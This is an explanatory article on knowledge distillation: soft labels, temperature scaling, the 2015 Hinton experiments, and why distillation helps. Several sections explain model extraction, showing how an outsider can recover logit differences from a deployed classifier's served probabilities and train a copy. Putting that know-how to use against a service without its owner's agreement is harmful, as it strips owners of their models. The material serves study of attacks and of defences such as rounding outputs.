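# Knowledge distillation from a deployed classifier's class probabilities when real data is available

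## Class probabilities, and what an outsider can do with them

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a large classifier, a program that assigns each input (such as a photograph or an e-mail) to one of a fixed list of classes, and its owner wants a smaller program that does nearly the same job with less computation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version.

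An outsider can use the same method without the owner's agreement. A customer who buys access to a classifier can submit inputs, store the answers and train a student on them. Security researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers. An outsider can use forms of distillation in which the student gets only the teacher's outputs and trains after the teacher is finished, but not forms that use the teacher's internal layers or train teacher and student together.

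Most attackers also hold some real data, which makes a successful copy hard to interpret. Somebody with fifty thousand labelled photographs can train a respectable classifier without a teacher. If they also query a commercial classifier and end up with a good student, most of the student's accuracy may still come from the photographs. How much the teacher's probabilities add depends on what they contain and on what the attacker already had.

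### Logits, softmax and temperature

A neural network that sorts inputs into $K$ classes ends by computing $K$ numbers called logits, one per class. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any particular value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. Suppose a classifier with the three classes cat, dog and truck gives a photograph the logits 5, 2 and 0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 156.8, so the probabilities are about 0.947 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.006 for truck.

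That complete list is the soft label. The hard label is just "cat", written as 1, 0, 0 for training. The 0.047 and the 0.006 are the non-target probabilities, which much of the literature calls dark knowledge. Together with the name of the top class, they determine the whole soft label, because the top probability is 1 minus their sum.

Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between them, which makes the probabilities more even. At $T=4$, the logits in the example become 1.25, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so the hard label is the same at every temperature.

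### What the student minimises

The inputs on which the student learns to match the teacher form the transfer set. For each of them the teacher supplies a soft label $p$, the student computes its own probabilities $q$, and training adjusts the student's parameters so that $q$ moves towards $p$. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is usually one of these two:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i \qquad\qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

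The left expression is the cross-entropy and the right one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They differ by $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which depends only on the teacher, so they are interchangeable for training the student.

A soft label can penalise errors that a hard label cannot. For example, one student might reproduce the teacher's probabilities exactly (0.947 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.006 for truck), while another swaps the values for dog and truck. Against the hard label "cat", both students have a loss of about 0.055, because the loss depends only on the probability assigned to cat. Against the soft label, the KL divergence is 0 for the first student and about 0.08 for the second.

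The owner normally has the true labels as well. Hinton and colleagues found that the best use of them was a second term in the loss:

$$L = T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + \lambda\,H(y, q)$$

The superscript means that the teacher and student both compute their probabilities at temperature $T$. The true label is $y$, and the second term uses the student's probabilities at temperature 1. The weight $\lambda$ works best when it is small, and the factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in proportion when $T$ changes. After training, the student uses temperature 1 again. This setting is still standard. For example, *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching* (2026) starts from a student that trains on both the true label and the teacher's distribution.

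An outsider often has to drop the second term because it requires true labels. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, describe an attacker who has neither the teacher's parameters nor any true labels, only unlabelled inputs and the probabilities the service returns for them. The loss then reduces to the KL divergence between the service's probabilities and the student's. The lack of labels is a limited handicap, since the owner's method doesn't strictly need them either. Hinton and colleagues allow a transfer set made up entirely of unlabelled data, and treat true labels as an improvement on the basic method. An attacker who has some labelled data can restore the second term for those inputs.

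### Getting the logits back

The other thing the outsider lacks is the logits. The owner's recipe raises the temperature inside the teacher's softmax, and a service that returns finished probabilities offers no such control. It turns out not to matter much. At temperature 1, the logarithm of the softmax formula is

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j \exp(z_j).$$

The term after the minus sign is the same for every class, so the log of each probability equals its logit minus a constant. An outsider can therefore find the difference between any two logits by subtracting their log probabilities.

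Converting logits to probabilities loses only their mean. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 105, 102 and 100. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) split the logits into their mean and their deviations from it, and in exact arithmetic the probabilities determine the deviations but not the mean. Somebody who wants to copy a classifier doesn't need the mean, because it doesn't affect any probability at any temperature.

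It follows that anyone can apply a temperature afterwards. Raise each served probability to the power $1/T$ and divide by the new total:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

This works because $p_i^{1/T}$ is $\exp(z_i/T)$ divided by a factor that is the same for every class, and rescaling to sum to 1 cancels that factor. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines distillation at temperature $T$ this way, as training on the other model's probabilities raised to the power $1/T$ and rescaled to sum to 1. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same formula for the student's side of the loss as well.

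In the example, the fourth roots of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006 are about 0.986, 0.466 and 0.28. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.73, gives 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, the same values that the owner gets from the logits. So Ullah and Khojasteh chose to have their attacker match the probabilities at temperature 1, and the interface did not require it.

The missing constant does cause trouble for losses that compare logits directly instead of passing them through a softmax. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) used such a loss, the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's logits and the student's. It reconstructed the teacher's logits by taking the log of each probability and subtracting the mean of those logs. The average error was 0.00002 or less on each of three image networks, compared with 3.9 to 5 for the plain log-probabilities. The reconstruction is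 this accurate because the true logits of all three networks averaged almost exactly zero, which softmax does not guarantee.

The correction also made the copies more accurate. When Truong and colleagues attacked a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, their student reached 88.1% accuracy with corrected logits and 73.2% with plain log-probabilities. The gap was much smaller for SVHN, a set of house-number digits photographed from the street, where the student reached 95.2% with corrected logits and 94.4% without the correction.

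### What rounding destroys

All of this assumes the service returns its probabilities with enough digits. If it rounds them, the attacker can still do the calculation, but with less precise inputs. The table repeats the cat, dog and truck example.

| Served probabilities | Logit gap, cat to dog | Logit gap, dog to truck | Attacker's values at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (0.947, 0.047, 0.006) | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.57, 0.27, 0.16 |
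| Two decimals (0.95, 0.05, 0.01) | 2.94 | 1.61 | 0.56, 0.27, 0.18 |
| One decimal (0.9, 0, 0) | none | none | 1, 0, 0 |

Rounding to two decimals does surprisingly little harm here. It affects the smallest probability most. A served 0.01 could stand for anything between 0.005 and 0.015, so the truck's logit is uncertain by about 1.1. At one decimal, the non-target probabilities round to zero, leaving the attacker with a hard label. Changing the temperature can't recover the lost classes, because it raises each probability to a positive power before renormalizing, and zero to any positive power is zero.

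The example understates how much information rounding to two decimals can remove, because its teacher is not very confident. Trained classifiers often put almost all the probability on one class. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the total probability their teachers gave to all the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the median over the test inputs was $8\times10^{-7}$. It was 0.006 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 0.0004 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has two hundred. So for at least half of the CIFAR-10 inputs, rounding to five decimals would still leave a single 1 and nine zeros. Rounding to three decimals would also leave a single 1 and zeros for at least half of the Tiny-ImageNet inputs.

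Hinton and colleagues thought that even very small probabilities were worth having, at least for handwritten digits. In their example, the teacher puts the chance that a certain handwritten 2 is really a 3 at one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the chance that it is a 7 at one in a billion ($10^{-9}$). For another 2, these values are swapped. At temperature 1, they have next to no effect on the loss. At $T=4$, counting only those three classes, they rise to about 0.03 and 0.005, which are large enough for the student to match. A service that rounds to six decimals reports the original $10^{-9}$ as zero. Ordinary floating-point numbers preserve both values because they keep a fixed number of significant digits however small the value. Owners can also round on purpose, as a defence, but then honest customers lose digits too.

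### Judging a copy

Researchers score a student in two ways. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which it gives the true class. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same class as the teacher, right or wrong. For $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, and writing $f$ for the teacher's top class and $\hat f$ for the student's,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big] \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big]$$

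where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

Jagielski and colleagues point out that accuracy and fidelity conflict once the teacher makes mistakes. If a teacher is right on 90 of 100 inputs, a student that is right on all 100 has a fidelity of only 90%, and a student with perfect fidelity has an accuracy of 90%. Equal accuracy doesn't imply agreement either. If teacher and student each get 90 right but fail on different inputs, they agree on 80. An attacker who wants a free classifier cares about accuracy, while one who wants to use the copy to find inputs that fool the original wants it to reproduce the original's errors.

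Fidelity in this sense measures only whether the two models' top classes match. Two models can agree on every test input while their probabilities for the other classes differ widely, so a high fidelity score does not prove that the student has learned the teacher's soft labels.

Finding out what the soft labels contributed requires comparing the student trained on them with other students. One useful baseline is a student trained without a teacher on the same real data with true labels, if the attacker has any. Another is a student trained on the same queries but with only the teacher's hard labels. The gap between this student and the soft-label student is what the non-target probabilities add. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, counts extraction as feasible even when a service returns only hard labels. Ullah and Khojasteh argue that an attacker who reads only the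 top class gains nothing that another equally accurate labeller would not provide. That seems about right for accuracy, though using the teacher still saves money for an attacker who would otherwise pay people to label the data. The claim is too strong for fidelity, because another labeller would make different mistakes, and an attacker seeking fidelity wants to reproduce the teacher's mistakes too.

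An attack's query budget is the number of inputs the attacker can have the teacher answer. It matters to an outsider, who pays for each query and may attract attention by sending too many, but not to an owner distilling their own model. Stored answers can be reused in training any number of times. In the published attacks reviewed by Oliynyk and colleagues, budgets range from under 10,000 queries to over a million. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that the budget is a ceiling chosen by the experimenters, and that a student may stop improving well before reaching it.

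### The real data an attacker may hold

An outsider is in the strongest position when they have part of the teacher's own training set, for instance because the owner trained on a public dataset. This data usually comes with true labels, and a good teacher will mostly predict the same ones. Its hard labels therefore add little on these inputs, so any substantial gain has to come from the rest of the information in its soft labels.

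The next case is fresh in-distribution data, meaning inputs from the same source as the training set that the teacher has never processed. Jagielski and colleagues consider it natural for an attacker to have such data, since someone who wants to steal a classifier presumably has inputs to classify. If the attacker has no labels for these inputs, even the top class comes from the teacher, so a comparison with hard labels is essential for measuring how much the probabilities helped. Oliynyk and colleagues put this case and the previous one into a single category, "original data". If half of a dataset trains the teacher and the attacker uses the other half, they count the attacker's half as original. This grouping makes sense for sorting attacks by difficulty, but it hides whether the attacker already had the labels.

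Surrogate data is real data from a different source. Oliynyk and colleagues divide it into data related to the teacher's task, such as other animal photographs for an animal classifier, and unrelated data. They consider related data perhaps the most realistic case for image classifiers, and also found it the least studied.

The student's accuracy can depend heavily on where the queries come from. Truong and colleagues tested several sources on a CIFAR-10 teacher with an accuracy of 95.5%. Queries from CIFAR-100 produced a student with 93.5% accuracy. The two datasets have different classes, but both come from one larger pool of small web images, so this surrogate was nearly in-distribution. The best student reached 66.6% with queries from SVHN, a set of house numbers, and only 37.2% with MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits. The source matters less when the task is easy. With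 an SVHN teacher, queries of pure random noise produced a student with over 84% accuracy. These figures do not separate the contribution of the full probabilities from that of the top class, but the non-target probabilities probably matter more on surrogate inputs. If a teacher has to classify a photograph of a tulip as a cat, dog or truck, no answer is correct, and the way it spreads its probability over the three is more informative than which class comes first.

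Some attackers have far too few real examples to serve as a transfer set and must make more by altering them or generating similar inputs. The categories used by Oliynyk and colleagues are based on the data's origin, not its amount, so a handful of in-distribution images falls in the same category as a complete training set. An attacker can also start from a public model already trained on millions of images, so that the student benefits from real data the attacker never had. Oliynyk and colleagues complain that many papers do not report whether their student started from such a model.

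Attackers with no real data must generate their queries, and they generally need far more of them. Truong and colleagues used 2 million queries for SVHN and 20 million for CIFAR-10, over three hundred times the number of images in that dataset. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, cut the number to 2,000 by drawing queries from a ready-made image generator, but their student agreed with the SVHN teacher on only 52.1% of inputs.

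## Distillation by the model's owner: the 2015 experiments of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean

An owner who distils a classifier has its logits, its whole training set with true labels, and no limit on queries. Any benefit from the soft labels is therefore a gain over training on about the best real data anyone could have for the task.

Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published the idea in 2006 as model compression. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015) credits them with pioneering the field. The 2006 teacher was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of many separately trained models and tends to be accurate but slow. Its owners ran unlabelled data through it, stored the scores and trained one neural network to reproduce them. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) reports that this network could have a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensemble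 and often match its accuracy.

Hinton and colleagues describe the 2006 loss as the squared difference between the ensemble's logits and the student's. Ba and Caruana used the same loss because squared error on the logits penalises an error of a given size equally for every class, however small the class's probability. In their experiments, matching logits worked better than matching the ordinary probabilities.

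One of Ba and Caruana's experiments also gives an early estimate of how much a teacher adds to real data. They had no spare recordings for TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, so the student trained on the same 1.1 million examples as the teacher. A wide network with a single layer of 400,000 nonlinear units had an error rate of 23.6% when it trained on the true labels, and 20.0% when it trained on the logits of a nine-network ensemble, whose own error rate was 18.5%. Ba and Caruana thought that reusing the training set held the student back, because the teacher had probably overfitted those examples. A similar comparison on CIFAR-10 gave a larger improvement, from 21.8% to 14.2%, but part of that gain may be due to the million unlabelled images they had added to the original 50,000.

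### The recipe

Hinton and colleagues trained the teacher with no concern for its size or speed. They computed its class probabilities on the transfer set at a temperature above 1, then used these as soft labels to train the student with the two-part loss $T^2 H(p^{(T)},q^{(T)})+\lambda H(y,q)$.

In the soft-label term, the student needs the same temperature as the teacher, because otherwise it would learn the wrong level of confidence. For example, the teacher with logits of 5, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and truck gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16 at $T=4$. A student trained to match those probabilities at temperature 1 would learn logits of 1.25, 0.5 and 0. It would still rank cat first, but it would be only 57% confident, and the true-label term would keep pushing it away from those probabilities. If the student also divides its logits by 4, it can match the soft label with logits of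 5, 2 and 0, and it is then as confident as the teacher at temperature 1.

The loss includes a true-label term because a small student usually can't match the soft labels exactly, and Hinton and colleagues found it helpful for the student to err in the direction of the correct answer. They also tried using the true labels to modify the soft ones, but two separate terms worked better. In *Dark knowledge*, the slides of a talk on the same work, they explain that the true-label term has a low weight $\lambda$ because the soft-label gradients are much smaller and vary less from one example to the next. They add that the true-label term matters for the best results even at a low weight.

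### The gradient, and why it needs a factor of T squared

Training changes each student logit $z_i$ in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that logit. Write $v_i$ for the teacher's logits and $p_i$ and $q_i$ for the probabilities of teacher and student at temperature $T$. Since $\log q_j = z_j/T - \log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}$ and the $p_j$ sum to 1, the soft-label loss is

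$$C = -\sum_j p_j\log q_j = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_j p_j z_j + \log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}.$$

Differentiating the first part gives $-p_i/T$. Differentiating the second gives $\frac{1}{T}\,e^{z_i/T}/\sum_k e^{z_k/T}$, which is $q_i/T$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\,(q_i-p_i).$$

This contains one visible factor of $1/T$. A further one is hidden in $q_i-p_i$, because a higher temperature makes both sets of probabilities more even and so brings them closer together. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, $e^{x}$ is close to $1+x$, and with $K$ classes

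$$q_i \approx \frac{1+z_i/T}{K+\sum_j z_j/T}.$$

Hinton and colleagues assume that the logits of each model average zero for every input. The sum in the denominator then disappears, leaving $q_i\approx(1+z_i/T)/K$, and likewise for the teacher. Substituting both into the gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{1}{KT^2}\,(z_i-v_i).$$

The soft-label gradient therefore shrinks as $1/T^2$, while the gradient of the true-label term doesn't depend on $T$. The factor $T^2$ in the loss cancels that shrinkage, so an experimenter can try several temperatures without retuning $\lambda$ for each one.

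The same formula shows that at high temperature, distillation is equivalent to the 2006 method of matching logits, since the gradient of $\tfrac12(z_i-v_i)^2$ is $z_i-v_i$, the same up to a constant factor. If the logits do not average to zero, the formula holds for each logit's deviation from its model's average. These deviations are exactly what an outsider can recover from served probabilities, so an attacker can match logits in this way too.

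The table uses the cat, dog and truck teacher and an untrained student whose three logits are all 0. Training raises a logit when its gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive.

| Temperature | Gradient (cat, dog, truck) | Gradient times $T^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.613, 0.286, 0.327 | −0.61, 0.29, 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.059, 0.016, 0.043 | −0.94, 0.26, 0.68 |
| 20 | −0.0023, 0.0004, 0.0019 | −0.91, 0.14, 0.77 |
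| High-temperature limit | approaches 0 | −0.89, 0.11, 0.78 |

Without the factor, going from $T=1$ to $T=20$ would make the push on the cat logit about 270 times weaker. The right-hand column also shows that training at $T=1$ lowers the non-target classes, dog and truck, almost equally, as it would with the hard label "cat", while at $T=20$ it lowers truck about five times as hard as dog.

A very high temperature isn't always best, though. Ordinary training hardly constrains the logits of classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability, so those logits could be mostly noise, but they could also hold useful information. Distillation gives them little weight at low temperatures and full weight at high ones, so Hinton and colleagues left the choice of temperature to experiment.

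### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST. Hinton and colleagues trained the teacher, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, on all 60,000 training images. To stop it from fitting these images too closely, they used strong regularisation, including dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They also shifted the images by up to two pixels. The teacher made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images.

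A smaller network with two hidden layers of 800 units, trained on the true labels without regularisation, made 146 errors. When the same network was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at $T=20$, it made 74. It trained on unshifted images without dropout and, according to the slides, still used the true labels. Adding the soft labels therefore reduced the small network's gap to the teacher from 79 errors to 7.

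Hinton and colleagues point out that the student benefited from the teacher's training on shifted digits, even though the student's own transfer set contained none. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because a small network trained without distillation but with shifted images and dropout would probably have made fewer than 146 errors. The experiment doesn't show how many fewer.

The best temperature depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units in each layer, all temperatures above 8 gave similar results. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better than higher or lower ones. Hinton and colleagues took this as strong evidence that ignoring the very negative logits helps a student that is too small to hold everything the teacher has learned.

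Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The resulting student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because the student, having trained without threes, had learned a bias for that class that was much too low. The bias is a constant that a network adds to a class's logit whatever the input. After they raised the bias for threes by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, 14 of them on threes, so it recognised 98.6% of the threes.

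It could do this because the soft labels for other digits contain information about threes. The slides show a handwritten 2 to which the teacher also assigns some probability of being a 0, 3, 7 or 8. From thousands of such labels, the student can learn what a 3 looks like. In a more extreme version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of the test images, and reducing its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6 lowered the error to 13.2%. True labels for the same images could only have taught it to answer 7 or 8, which is wrong for about four fifths of the test set.

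Hinton and colleagues chose both bias corrections to give the best results on the test set. Somebody with no labelled threes would have to set the bias another way. Even before correction, though, the student trained on 7s and 8s classified more than half of the test images correctly. This suggests that missing classes need not ruin a copy if the copier can see the non-target probabilities.

### Speech recognition

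The second set of experiments used a slightly outdated version of the acoustic model behind Android voice search. The model took in 26 slices of audio, each starting 10 milliseconds after the last, and assigned one slice to one of 14,000 classes of speech sound. It had 85 million parameters and was trained on about 2,000 hours of spoken English, or 700 million examples. Frame accuracy is the share of slices that the model classifies correctly, and word error rate measures the mistakes in the final transcript.

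Hinton and colleagues trained ten such models that differed only in their random starting weights, and used the average of their predictions as the teacher. The student was a single model of the same size as each of the ten, trained with a relative weight of 0.5 on the true labels. In a separate experiment, they trained a student on about 3% of the data, some 20 million examples, using one model trained on the full set as the teacher.

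| System | Training data | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, true labels | 100% | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 100% | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Student of the ensemble | 100% | 60.8% | 10.7% |
| Single model, true labels | 3% | 44.5% | not reported |
| Student of the full-data model | 3% | 57.0% | not reported |

Trained on all the data, the student kept 1.9 of the ensemble's 2.2 percentage points of extra frame accuracy and needed a tenth of the computation to run. The benefit to users was small, since the word error rate fell by only 0.2 points.

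When Hinton and colleagues trained on only 3% of the data, soft labels raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. The model trained on true labels alone peaked at 44.5% and then got much worse, so they had to stop its training early. The student, which according to the slides also saw the true labels, settled at 57.0% without early stopping, within two points of a model trained on all the data. Both networks trained on the 3% had the same inputs, so the soft labels must have conveyed much of what the teacher had learned from the other 97%.

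### Why soft labels help

Hinton and colleagues emphasised similarity between classes. A classifier has a tiny chance of mistaking a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot, and the true label includes neither probability. In their account, the student benefits because it can learn from the non-target probabilities which classes resemble each other, and for which inputs.

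They also noted that soft labels make the gradients less noisy. Suppose that 60% of people would read an untidy digit as a 4 and 40% as a 9, and that the student gives 4 a probability of $q$. A true label records only one reading, so the gradient on the logit for 4 is $q-1$ if the label is 4 and $q$ if it is 9. A soft label of 0.6 gives $q-0.6$ every time, which is the weighted average of those two values. Because the gradient has the same average but varies less, the student needs fewer examples.

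A rival account holds that soft labels help mainly because they don't put all the probability on one class. Label smoothing, a standard form of regularisation, takes a little probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over the others. This discourages overconfidence but gives no information about which classes are alike. If distillation works for the same reason, the teacher's particular non-target probabilities don't matter, and an attacker who saw only the top class could get the same benefit by applying label smoothing.

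Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, tested this by removing information from the soft labels. Their students had the same design and size as their teachers, so no compression was involved. The gradient splits into a term for the top class and a sum over all the others. When the teacher is right, the top-class term resembles ordinary training that gives more weight to examples on which the teacher is confident. They therefore trained two kinds of altered student. One learned from labels that kept the teacher's top probability but randomly shuffled the remaining values among the other classes. The other learned only from true labels, with each image weighted by the teacher's top probability. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-100 for four sizes of DenseNet, a type of image network.

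| Network | Teacher, true labels | Intact soft labels | Scrambled non-target values | Confidence weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

Intact soft labels lowered the error by about 1.0 point on average, and scrambled ones by about 0.4, so more than half of the gain depended on which class had which probability. Furlanello and colleagues write that confidence weights helped three models out of four, but in their results the weights helped two, made no difference to one and hurt one.

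These differences are small enough for chance to matter. Furlanello and colleagues trained a second student from each intact teacher with a different random seed. For the smallest network, the second student's error was 17.61%, compared with 16.95% for the first, a gap larger than any of the gains from scrambled labels. The consistency of the results across four networks is more persuasive than any single figure. Contrary to the 2015 advice on true labels, adding the true-label term made all four students worse than training on soft labels alone, because a student as large as its teacher has less need of true labels to steer its errors toward the correct class.

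Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, went further and replaced the teacher with a fake one that gives every class the same probability. At temperature 1, their loss with weight $\alpha$ on this fake teacher is the same, apart from a constant, as cross-entropy against the label

$$(1-\alpha)\,y_i+\frac{\alpha}{K},$$

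which is label smoothing. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Across more than 4,000 trained models for images, audio and text, this control frequently produced the largest improvements in accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation acts largely as a regulariser.

Their result is hard to dismiss, but their students mostly had the teacher's own training data and design, so there was little left to learn from the teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data. Their teacher trained on all of CIFAR-100, and pairs of otherwise identical students trained on a fraction of it, one with true labels and the other with soft labels. Another student used label smoothing.

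| Share of the training data | Accuracy with true labels | Change with label smoothing | Change with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Label smoothing adds about half a point at every dataset size. Distillation adds at least fifty times as much when the student has a tenth of the data, so its gain there doesn't come from smoothing. On CIFAR-10 the gain from distillation was smaller but followed the same pattern, with 6.0 points at a tenth of the data and 1.5 with all of it. Lanzillotta and colleagues describe smoothing and distillation as similar when the student has all the data, but the figures still differ by a factor of four or more.

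The 2015 run without threes supports the same conclusion. Label smoothing would attach the same probability of "3" to every image in that transfer set, and a student can't learn the shape of a digit from a constant. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) adds evidence from a setting where the classes have no real resemblances. The teacher memorised randomly generated data, and its students, trained on soft labels for some of the items, got a better than trivial share of the remaining items right. The soft labels seem to have revealed the teacher's own function, including its arbitrary parts, since similarity in the everyday sense can't explain the result.

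The regularisation account fits best when the student has all the teacher's data, and the dark-knowledge account when some of that data is missing. Attackers usually lack data, which is when the non-target probabilities are most useful. The gradient-noise account is harder to test separately, because a soft label that describes an ambiguous input more accurately also describes class similarity more accurately.

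### When ordinary training does as well or better

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) trained ResNet18, a fairly small image network, on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes. Its error was 30.24% with true labels alone. They then added soft labels from three teachers at $T=4$.

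| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error if distillation stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| ResNet34 | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

With every teacher, the student did slightly worse than when it was trained on the true labels, and it did worst with the most accurate teacher. On CIFAR-10 the student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the teacher grew. Raising the temperature did not help, which counts against the explanation that larger teachers are so confident that their soft labels become almost hard. Cho and Hariharan concluded that a small student lacks the capacity to imitate a large teacher, a problem known as the capacity gap. Their measurements only partly support this conclusion. Students disagreed with larger teachers more often on test images, but on training images the increase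 was small and irregular.

The soft labels helped early in training but did harm towards the end, when the student had to trade one loss against the other. The remedy was to switch them off partway and finish on the true labels, which produced the errors in the last column, all below 30.24%. The more accurate teachers still produced the less accurate students. Distilling first into a medium-sized network and then into the small one made almost no difference, but stopping the teacher's training early did help.

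*Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) offers an explanation based on the soft labels. At the same temperature, larger teachers gave less varied probabilities to the wrong classes than smaller teachers did, although the most likely wrong classes were mostly the same. If this explanation is right, the larger teacher has similar knowledge, but its soft labels contain less of it.

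Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, replaced such case-by-case findings with a formula. They worked with language models, which are classifiers whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. Teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and training sets ran up to 512 billion tokens. The students trained on soft labels alone at temperature 1, which had given the best students. The measure of success is cross-entropy on held-out text, where lower is better. The formula for the student's cross-entropy is

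$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's cross-entropy, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the cross-entropy that a student of that size would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The final bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher's cross-entropy.

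The capacity gap arises because $L_T$ has two opposing effects on the student's loss. A better teacher lowers the first term, but it raises the factors in front of the final bracket because its predictions are harder to imitate. The second effect begins to outweigh the first around $L_T/\tilde L_S=d_1$, so the turning point depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could learn by itself. The teacher's size matters only through its cross-entropy. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the gap as one in learning capacity, of which a difference in size is a special case. The formula fitted their measurements to within about 1%.

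It also implies limits on when distillation is worthwhile. Given enough data or computation, ordinary training always does at least as well as distillation. Below a threshold of data or computation that rises with the student's size, distillation is more efficient, provided that the teacher already exists or will have other uses. An owner who needs one small model and has no teacher is better off training it directly. Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that distillation can save data without saving computation. In two of their three pairings of language models, distillation used more computation than training on true labels to reach the same result, once they included the computation needed to run the teacher.

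Later work on language models has mostly refined this picture. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the scaling law that the best teacher for a student depends on the student's training budget. In on-policy distillation, the student writes text and the teacher supplies probabilities for what the student wrote. *SOD* (2026) found that under the standard version of this method, a student of 0.6 billion parameters did worse with a teacher of 14 billion than with one of 4 billion. Adjusting the weight of the teacher's signal at each step reversed the order. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the benefit of a larger teacher levelled off once the teacher was near the student's size, and when two teachers had equal scores, the larger one tended to be the worse teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought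 Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), which concerns students trained on a teacher's written reasoning, found the capacity gap in only some tasks and settings.

More soft labels can also do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes from Busbridge and colleagues' data that, beyond a certain number of teacher-labelled examples, a student that could have surpassed its teacher starts to overfit to the teacher. That would be a problem for the model's owner, but perhaps not for an outsider who wants a faithful copy.

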